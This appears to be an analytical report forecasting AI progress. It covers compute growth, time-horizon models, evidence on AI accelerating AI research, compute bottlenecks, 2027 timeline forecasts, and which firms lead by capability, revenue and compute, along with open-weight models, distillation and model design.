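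Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require the whole industry's capital expenditure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. A forecast of world compute will therefore understate the growth in the leading developers' compute for the next two or three years, but should predict it well after that.

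### A model in which progress depends on compute

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect that trend to compute with two equations:

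Time horizon = F(A × C)

Yearly improvement in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is the compute used for training and E is the compute used for experiments. A measures how good the training methods are, so that doubling A is worth as much as doubling C. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, more experiments lead to faster improvement. A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last.

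The second equation has no term for researchers. The model assumes that experiments limit how fast methods improve, and that extra researchers, human or AI, would make no difference. These assumptions rule out AI speeding up its own development without more chips.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is a constant times E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so methods end up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, both A and C then grow in step with the total. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if F is a power law. With γ as its exponent, the result is:

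Growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving fourfold annual growth gives twofold growth, or one doubling a year instead of two. If compute growth halves, the growth of time horizons also halves, and their doubling time goes from seven months to 14.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, which means that ten times the compute with unchanged methods makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values and compute growing fourfold a year, the time horizon would double every 6.8 months. That is close to the seven months METR observed, but both estimates are so rough that the match could be luck.

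The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans as of September 2025, which continued the past trend until about 2028 and then slowed. Under those plans, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. Suppose horizons double every seven months for two years and every 14 months after that. The slowdown then delays a milestone five doublings away by 11 months and one ten doublings away by almost four years.

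Adding researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, the growth of time horizons would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. This version counts only human researchers, though, whose numbers grow slowly.

### How the model has held up

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same methods but different amounts of compute, so a logarithmic plot of time horizon against compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families. After each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation across 30 data points.

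The line flattens for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the ratio of data to model size varied. Correcting for this raises the R² to 0.949, but a curve that bends downwards fits better still, at 0.972. If returns diminish in this way, a compute slowdown would delay reaching a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

Two families of models are a small sample, and they can't test the second equation at all because methods don't vary within a family. The claim that only experiments limit research is an assumption, and it matters more to the dispute about AI researchers than any other part of the model.

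Since the model's publication, time horizons have grown much faster than it predicts. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, they were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Under the model, that pace would have required compute to grow about fifteenfold a year, but OpenAI's grew about fourfold.

The 2033 date for a one-month horizon now looks much too late. If the simple trend would have reached that horizon in the middle of 2029, it was six doublings away at the start of 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach it in autumn 2027, before the slowdown in spending that produced the 2033 date. OpenAI's spending has also stayed close to its old trend so far, so nobody has yet seen how a slowdown affects progress.

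According to the forum post, the faster pace will probably be temporary. Developers had been moving compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the successes. It started with a small share of their compute, so for a while the amount it used could grow much faster than the total. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. In those fields, a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the gain may be smaller in other kinds of work.

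If a one-time shift caused the acceleration, the proportional rule could still describe progress after the shift ends. The table applies the rule to several rates of compute growth. The right-hand column assumes that progress keeps today's faster pace as long as compute grows fourfold.

| Compute growth per year | Doubling time if fourfold growth gives 7 months | Doubling time if fourfold growth gives 3.6 months |
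|---|---|---|
| 4× | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.6× (recent world growth) | 10 months | 5 months |
| 1.8× (slower growth after 2028) | 17 months | 8 months |
| 1.4× (flat spending, better chips) | 29 months | 15 months |

Time horizons have limits as a measure of AI progress. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would let a company replace its software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that such capabilities were getting harder to measure.

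### AI that does AI research

The main objection to the model is that AI can now do part of the researchers' work. A developer can run thousands of copies of an AI model, and each new AI model may be a better researcher than the last. Methods could then improve faster even if compute grew no faster than before.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, staffing figures and training compute, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as March 2024 to October 2025. The team was confident that faster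 growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI.

The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Most of the benchmarks use tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

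Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

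### Whether research needs more chips

A doubling of the pace does not show that progress could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and as the easy ideas run out, each further gain may take more experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a formula that economists use for production:

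Pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labour, both relative to today. The parameter ρ measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour cannot raise the pace above a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and there is no ceiling.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
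|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 6× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 6× | 32× |
| 0 | 3.2× | 10× | none |

One estimate of ρ, from US manufacturing, is about −0.4. Epoch AI used this estimate to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop any acceleration from software alone. Other estimates, from the wider economy, range from −1.2 to −0.15.

Forethought gives several reasons why those estimates may not apply to AI research. Economists usually measure ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. The estimates also cover additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. Better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a developer can run more experiments on the same chips.

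A sceptic could object that small experiments are no substitute for large ones, because some methods work only at the scale of the leading models. Forethought replies that progress in methods has not slowed, even though the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's compute for a decade, so the world can now run fewer experiments near that scale. But the leading developers' own compute grew much faster than the world's, at least in recent years, which weakens this reply.

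Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10–40% chance that better methods alone could one day deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a single year. In the table, ten times the labour makes research 2.4 to 3.2 times faster for any ρ between −0.4 and 0. METR's estimate of a doubling in 2026 is therefore compatible with either a low ceiling or no ceiling.

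Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a related question. Better AI makes research more productive, and more productive research makes better AI. Progress keeps accelerating without more chips or staff only if each round of this loop is stronger than the one before. They express the condition as a product of three terms:

Return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per gain in methods > 1

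They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the first term at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been at most about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained about 16 points in little over a year. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the last few points can have added much more than the average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing.

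Later self-reports would exceed the threshold if they were reliable. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, the reported speed-up reached 12, three times the April figure. If the speed-up really tripled in those six months, each point was worth more than 15% unless the models gained about eight points or more. The two surveys asked different people in different ways, so the reported increase is a reason to measure the effect properly, but it isn't evidence that the condition holds.

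Evidence for a compute bottleneck has also grown since Forethought's analysis. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training methods improve about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many new methods help only in large training runs, AI researchers could invent them faster than developers could get the compute to use them. However, researchers may have favoured such methods because they expected compute to grow, and might look for others if compute stopped growing.

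AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A chip running an AI researcher can't also run an experiment, so a developer can't multiply its AI researchers without limit even if ρ is favourable.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, drew the boldest conclusion from METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

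From METR's figures, they calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given that less than a 4% chance by November. They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| What the method assumes | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
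| The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of research tasks that Anthropic automates keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Each capability point keeps adding more speed-up than the last | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model is right, on the paths that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies. All five methods depend on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on what Anthropic and its staff have reported, so an error in those figures would move most of the dates together. The February date moves later if the model also has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

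AI Futures Project has often revised its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for full automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. Large revisions are reasonable when the evidence changes this fast, but they suggest the next one could be large too.

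In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but did not rule out experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. In a model Tadepalli borrows from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

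Anthropic's compute bill reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, and Epoch AI estimates nearly $10 billion for the third. Much of the increase served new customers, but if even a constant share went to experiments, experimental compute grew far faster than the usual fourfold a year. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, that growth would make methods improve faster without any help from AI.

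Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that staff report. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep the latest AI instead of a much older model. Tadepalli calculates from this that AI makes each researcher about 1.3 times faster and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times faster.

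Multiplying that by the 1.24 from extra experiments gives about 1.4, which is also METR's figure when it includes other companies' models. The match shows that a much smaller contribution from AI fits part of the evidence, but it doesn't prove Tadepalli right. Tadepalli also thinks the true effect of AI is somewhat larger than the OpenAI survey implies. For late 2026, a speed-up from AI of between 1.1 and 1.7 is defensible, and the AI Futures Project's dates depend on a value at the top of that range.

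An AI that can replace the best AI researchers may still be worse than experts in other fields. Programming and machine learning offer quick, automatic feedback, while a model learning to run a factory or treat patients may need data that developers can collect only slowly. METR studied only AI research, so we can't tell from its results how much longer AI would take to surpass experts in other fields. The group's 35–65% forecast is therefore less well supported than its forecast for AI researchers.

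### If compute growth slows

Slower growth in compute would not stop progress. Suppose the world spends the same amount on chips every year, each dollar buys 40% more compute than the year before, and owners keep their old chips running. Because most of the existing compute is less than a year old, the total would still grow by about 86% in the first year, 65% in the second and 55% in the third.

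The largest training systems would slow down more abruptly, because a developer spending a fixed amount on one gets more compute only when chips improve. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that their growth would fall from 3.55-fold a year to about 1.4-fold. Methods would keep improving, but much more slowly. With compute growing 1.4-fold a year and λ/β at 0.95, they would improve almost 1.4-fold a year once the model reached a steady state, compared with 3.7-fold when compute grows fourfold.

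A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the chips they already have. They guess that if companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether, the rate of improvement in methods would take two or three years to halve.

The second equation of Whitfill and colleagues gives a way to check that guess. If experimental compute has been growing fourfold a year and then stops growing:

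Years until the improvement rate halves = 1 ÷ (λ × ln 4)

If λ = 1, so that doubling the experiments doubles the rate of discovery, the rate halves in about nine months. A delay of two to three years requires a λ of 0.24 to 0.36, at which extra experiments would add much less. Nobody has measured λ well enough to choose between these values, so a forecaster should allow for a lag of anywhere from several months to three years.

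A forecaster can combine the effects of compute growth and AI's help with research by measuring progress in years at the old pace, which is the pace when compute grew fourfold a year and AI gave no help. The table covers 2027 to 2029. It assumes that the leading developers' compute grows fourfold in 2027 and then at the rate shown, that progress follows the proportional rule without lag, and that AI multiplies the pace by a constant factor.

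| Compute growth in 2028 and 2029 | No speed-up from AI | Speed-up of 1.4 | Speed-up of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.0 years | 4.2 years | 6.0 years |
| 2.6× | 2.4 years | 3.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 1.8× | 1.8 years | 2.6 years | 3.7 years |
| 1.4× | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 3.0 years |

Flat spending after 2027 would bring as much progress as the old trend with a speed-up of 2, and half as much with no speed-up. The assumed speed-up matters as much here as the choice between the fastest and slowest growth in compute, but analysts have far better data on chips and power than on how much AI helps researchers. The figures in the right-hand column could be too low if AI's contribution keeps growing, and the one in the bottom row could be too high if AI researchers run short of chips for their experiments.

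## Forecasting which firms and kinds of model will lead

More compute and better methods make AI as a whole more capable, but many people who use forecasts also want to know who will be ahead. A lender has to choose which developers to lend to, and a business that builds its software around one company's model may regret that choice if another company pulls ahead. In late 2026, the answer to who would lead depended on what "lead" meant.

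### What "lead" can mean

Test scores are the most common way to define which model leads. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026 with roughly equal scores. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also lists a test of six models on tasks that the institute's staff do. None met the standard the institute expects of employees, but Fable 5.2 came 17 points closer than GPT-6.2 Astra. Earlier versions of the two models also had different strengths. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, GPT-6 Astra was best at operating desktop software, while Fable 5.1 did well on long jobs with many tools.

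Anthropic leads by revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that the companies count sales through cloud platforms differently, with Anthropic booking everything the customer pays and OpenAI only the cut it receives. Adjusting for this would have to remove 41% of Anthropic's revenue to reverse the order, but a smaller adjustment could change the date when Anthropic overtook OpenAI. At the end of March, the reported run rates (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) were about $30 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI, so removing a sixth of Anthropic's would have made them equal.

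Anthropic is also ahead on profit, at least on adjusted figures. It had an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its share prospectus (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Under standard accounting rules it lost $80 billion in those six months, mostly because notes that convert into its shares had risen in value. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter alone (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*).

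OpenAI has the most users. ChatGPT has reached a billion a week, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Google's Gemini app passed a billion a month in August, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026), but a monthly count is easier to reach because it includes people who open the app only once or twice a month. Google was gaining, though, and *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) names Gemini as the main challenger.

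| Measure | Ahead | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly tied | |
| Epoch AI's own work tasks, November 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI, 17 points lower |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, $17 billion | OpenAI, $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | Anthropic, +10% (first half of 2026) | OpenAI, −109% (third quarter) |
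| Users | OpenAI, 1 billion a week | Google, over 1 billion a month |
| Compute used, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 1.7 million H100-equivalents | Google DeepMind, 1.6 million |
| AI compute owned, end of 2025 | Google, about 5 million H100-equivalents | Meta, 2.3 million |

A forecast question therefore has to specify the measure, the data source and the date. "Will Anthropic report more revenue than OpenAI for 2027?" has a clear answer if the question also specifies how to count cloud sales. Google is hard to include because it reports sales of its models together with the rest of its cloud revenue.

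### Does infrastructure decide the winner?

Some investors expect the developer with the most compute to win. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI has made this case to its investors. Kim thinks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was right to order so much compute, and that Anthropic will probably suffer for having underestimated demand.

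Epoch AI estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
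| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Even the ranking of firms by compute at a past date is uncertain. If the errors in the estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are independent, the ranges imply only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute.

Google as a company is far ahead of both, with about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's compute serves Google Cloud, which sells both computing capacity and Google's own models. DeepMind shares the other half with systems such as those that recommend videos. Google also earns money from a rival by renting many of its chips to Anthropic.

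Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026 despite starting the year with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, so compute alone did not decide which firm led. Anthropic's revenue run rate was $9 billion at the start of the year, against roughly $21 billion for OpenAI, and had reached $47 billion by May, according to Fortune (2026). Its spending on compute rose much more slowly. Tully calculates that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and more than two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. You and Bye suggest that coding agents had crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic owned very little of the equipment behind this growth. Its capital expenditure for the half-year was $482 million, about what the largest cloud companies were spending every few hours to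 every few days.

The third quarter looks better for Kim's argument. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47%, while OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% after new models and aggressive price cuts. A company with spare compute can afford to cut prices, whereas one that has to cap usage gains little by attracting more customers. Anthropic still added more revenue than OpenAI, $5.4 billion against $3.3 billion, but that was less than the roughly $6.9 billion it had added the quarter before, so its larger base doesn't fully explain the slowdown.

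Compute can also move quickly from one firm to another. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models. In May 2026 the company, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. On the end-of-2025 figures, the 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 were half of SpaceXAI's compute and equal to a quarter of Anthropic's. Counting them as Anthropic's instead of SpaceXAI's raises Anthropic's compute from 1.9 times SpaceXAI's to 4.7 times.

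It could lose them again just as fast. Willison (2026) quotes terms from SpaceX's prospectus: $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side able to end the contract on 90 days' notice. The full contract is worth roughly $45 billion, but because of the notice period only about $3.75 billion is committed at any time. A forecaster who had projected either company's compute from its construction sites would have missed the deal.

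Compute limits how much a developer can sell. A developer with enough demand can rent more, but only while others have spare capacity, and probably at a high price. Anthropic no longer relies on such rentals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year from October 2026, compared with the $40 billion a year it was spending on compute in summer 2026. In this case revenue came before the infrastructure, which matters for the forecast.

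### Why a total is easier to forecast than a share

When a customer moves from one developer to another, the forecast for each developer is wrong, but the forecast for their total is still right. For example, a forecaster might expect one firm to earn $110 billion and its rival $100 billion, with a typical error of $30 billion on each.

| How the two errors are related | Typical error in the total | Chance that the first firm leads |
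|---|---|---|
| One firm tends to gain what the other loses (correlation −0.5) | 14% | 58% |
| Independent | 20% | 59% |
| Both depend mostly on total demand (correlation +0.8) | 27% | 70% |

In the middle row, a forecaster who can predict the total to within about 20% is only slightly better than a coin toss at naming the leader. The bottom row is an exception to the usual rule. When most of the uncertainty is about overall demand for AI, a surprise moves both firms in the same direction, so the total is harder to predict and the ranking is easier.

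Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 revenues show both effects. The forecast below extends each company's 2025 growth rate for seven months, using the run rates that You and Bye collected.

| Annual run rate | End of 2025 | Forecast for summer 2026 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $9 billion | $32 billion | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $21 billion | $46 billion | over $40 billion |
| Together | $30 billion | $78 billion | $105 billion |

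The forecast for Anthropic's revenue is too low by half. The forecast for Anthropic and OpenAI combined is too low by only a quarter, partly because OpenAI fell short. But OpenAI's shortfall offsets only a small part of the error, because most of Anthropic's unexpected revenue came from new demand for coding agents, which didn't take revenue from OpenAI. Anthropic's share of their combined revenue rose from 30% to 62% in that time.

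Small gaps between the leaders make it harder to forecast who will lead on a given date. When two models tie on an index, the next release by either company changes the order, and a delay from December to January can decide who leads at the end of the year. Who leads for most of a year depends less on exact release dates.

Good methods also spread, because researchers publish, change employers and study rival products. A company's advantage may therefore be gone within months, which makes it harder to forecast who will lead. Forecasts of total progress are hardly affected, and may even be easier, since a method that one company misses will probably turn up at another.

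### Open-weight models and the DeepSeek surprise

Companies that publish their models' parameters have stayed close behind those that don't. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag at about four months since January 2026, slightly longer than in October 2025. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A constant lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. If time horizons double every seven months, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about two-thirds as long. If they double every 3.6 months, it can handle tasks less than half as long.

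Whether this matters depends on the work. Gjorgjievski's *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* (2026) tested both models on 47 office tasks in software such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Anthropic's Fable 5 completed all of them and the open-weight GLM-5.2 completed 45. Two failures are too few to measure a gap, and most of the tasks were evidently too easy to separate the models, which is useful to know for a business that mostly has tasks like these. The gap in revenue is large. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms, which publish many of the best open-weight models, earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Revenue understates how much people use open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without paying its developer.

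In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. It expected the lag to shorten in 2025, mainly because of Meta's Llama models. The lag did shorten, but Llama 4 disappointed many users, and the gap was narrowed instead by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that few people outside the field had heard of when Epoch made its forecast. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics four months after OpenAI had first shown o1 to the public.

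DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model it trained with far less compute than its rivals used. V3 is a mixture of experts, which means that only some of its parameters work on each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP

The same formula gives 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. V3 performed at least as well on most tests with less than a tenth of the compute.

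DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million. Newspapers compared this with the entire budgets of American developers, although the figure left out research and failed experiments. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value, as investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips. World compute still tripled during 2025. A surprise about which firm can make a good model doesn't have to change the forecast for total compute. Cheaper models may even increase demand for chips by making more uses affordable.

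### The dispute over distillation

American developers offer another explanation for the short lag, which is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its models' outputs this way to build competitors. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published later that year, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They did acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 included text that those models had written.

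DeepSeek's R1 paper shows that distillation works. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, in two ways. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while the version trained on solutions written by R1 solved 73% and took much less compute. A small developer with access to a strong model's answers can therefore skip much of the expensive work.

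It is harder to say how much of the lag this explains. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it and must have worked out at least part of the method itself. But final answers alone are valuable training data, and a developer can collect them through many accounts without the model's owner noticing.

If the leading developers managed to block distillation, the lag would grow back towards the 5 to 22 months of 2024 if distillation supplies most of the followers' progress, but only a little if it mainly saves them money. The lag could also grow if developers kept their best models for internal use, because followers can't distil a model they can't access. It is also hard to make a model better than the one it mostly imitates, so an open-weight model that took a clear lead would be strong evidence against the view that distillation explains all of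 the followers' progress.

### How scarcity favours different designs

Limits on power, memory and capital affect which kinds of model do well. V3's design suits a company short of processing speed, because it does about a twentieth of the calculation per token that a model of its size would otherwise need. It doesn't save memory in the same way, because all 671 billion parameters have to stay loaded. In 8-bit form they take up about 671 gigabytes, which requires three of Nvidia's B300 chips. When high-bandwidth memory is the scarce part, smaller or compressed models gain an advantage.

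Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they use frontier models, and billions if they use efficient open models. Memory accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. If memory stays scarce, developers of large models will have to charge more or serve fewer people, and some customers will switch to small models that are good enough.

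Buyers already hesitate to pay for the largest models. In July 2026, customers of the payments company Ramp put 8% of their spending on Anthropic's models into Fable 5, the largest general model, and 28% into the cheaper Opus 4.8 (Willison, 2026). Yet Fable 5 was much more capable. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8. When asked whether large or small models will lead, a forecaster again needs to know whether the question is about ability or sales.

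Models that reason at length write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The first to become widely known, OpenAI's o1, appeared in September 2024 and solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition on which GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, had solved 12%. Some forecasters had already identified parts of the approach. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that using 10 to 100 times more compute on each answer could often replace a tenfold increase in training compute. But Epoch AI's 2024 study, published a month before o1, still treated training on a model's own checked solutions as unproven. Knowing that a method could work was not enough to predict when it would work or which company would succeed with it first.

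Developers can delay much of a model's cost by spending less on training and having the model reason for longer when it answers. Suppose one model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per request. Another costs $100 million to train but ten cents per request, because it reasons at length to reach the same quality. The second is cheaper in total up to 10 billion requests. A service with a billion weekly users who each send ten requests would reach that number in a week, but a company that sells help with difficult engineering problems might never reach it. When investors are cautious, the second design is easier to finance because the developer pays most of the cost after customers have started paying. A memory shortage makes this design harder to run, since the chip has to store data about every token of a long chain of reasoning until the answer is finished.

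A power shortage favours models that do the most useful work per watt, which are often small or specialised models, provided they can do the job. Specialised systems get less attention than chatbots but use a lot of compute. In mid-2025, about half of Meta's AI chips were running recommender systems. Start-ups that specialise earn far less than the leading makers of general models. The Decoder reports that ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent, have each passed $500 million a year in revenue, less than 1% of what Anthropic and OpenAI earn together. If compute became much more expensive, some of the work now done by general models would probably move to specialised ones.

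### How well forecasters have named winners

The best-documented success was a simple extrapolation. In early 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue could overtake OpenAI's around the middle of the year. It fitted a trend to each company's revenue from the date the company first reported $1 billion a year, and found that Anthropic's was growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. On reported figures, Anthropic was ahead by the end of March, about a quarter earlier than forecast.

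Other reasonable choices would have given worse dates. The time until one company overtakes another is:

Years = ln(leader's revenue ÷ follower's revenue) ÷ ln(follower's growth ÷ leader's growth)

Starting from the run rates at the end of 2025, $21 billion for OpenAI and $9 billion for Anthropic, the formula has Anthropic catching up in 0.8 years, or October 2026. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025, which would have moved the date to March 2027. One commenter on the forecast expected Anthropic to grow only three to five times in 2026 and thought it would be lucky to catch up by December. Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in December 2025 that passing OpenAI within a year was perhaps the most likely outcome. He was also right about which company would lead, but it happened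 sooner than he forecast.

The companies' own revenue projections were also too low. The Information reported that the two had projected a combined $85 billion for 2027 and called the figure optimistic. In the third quarter of 2026, their combined revenue was already running at $108 billion a year.

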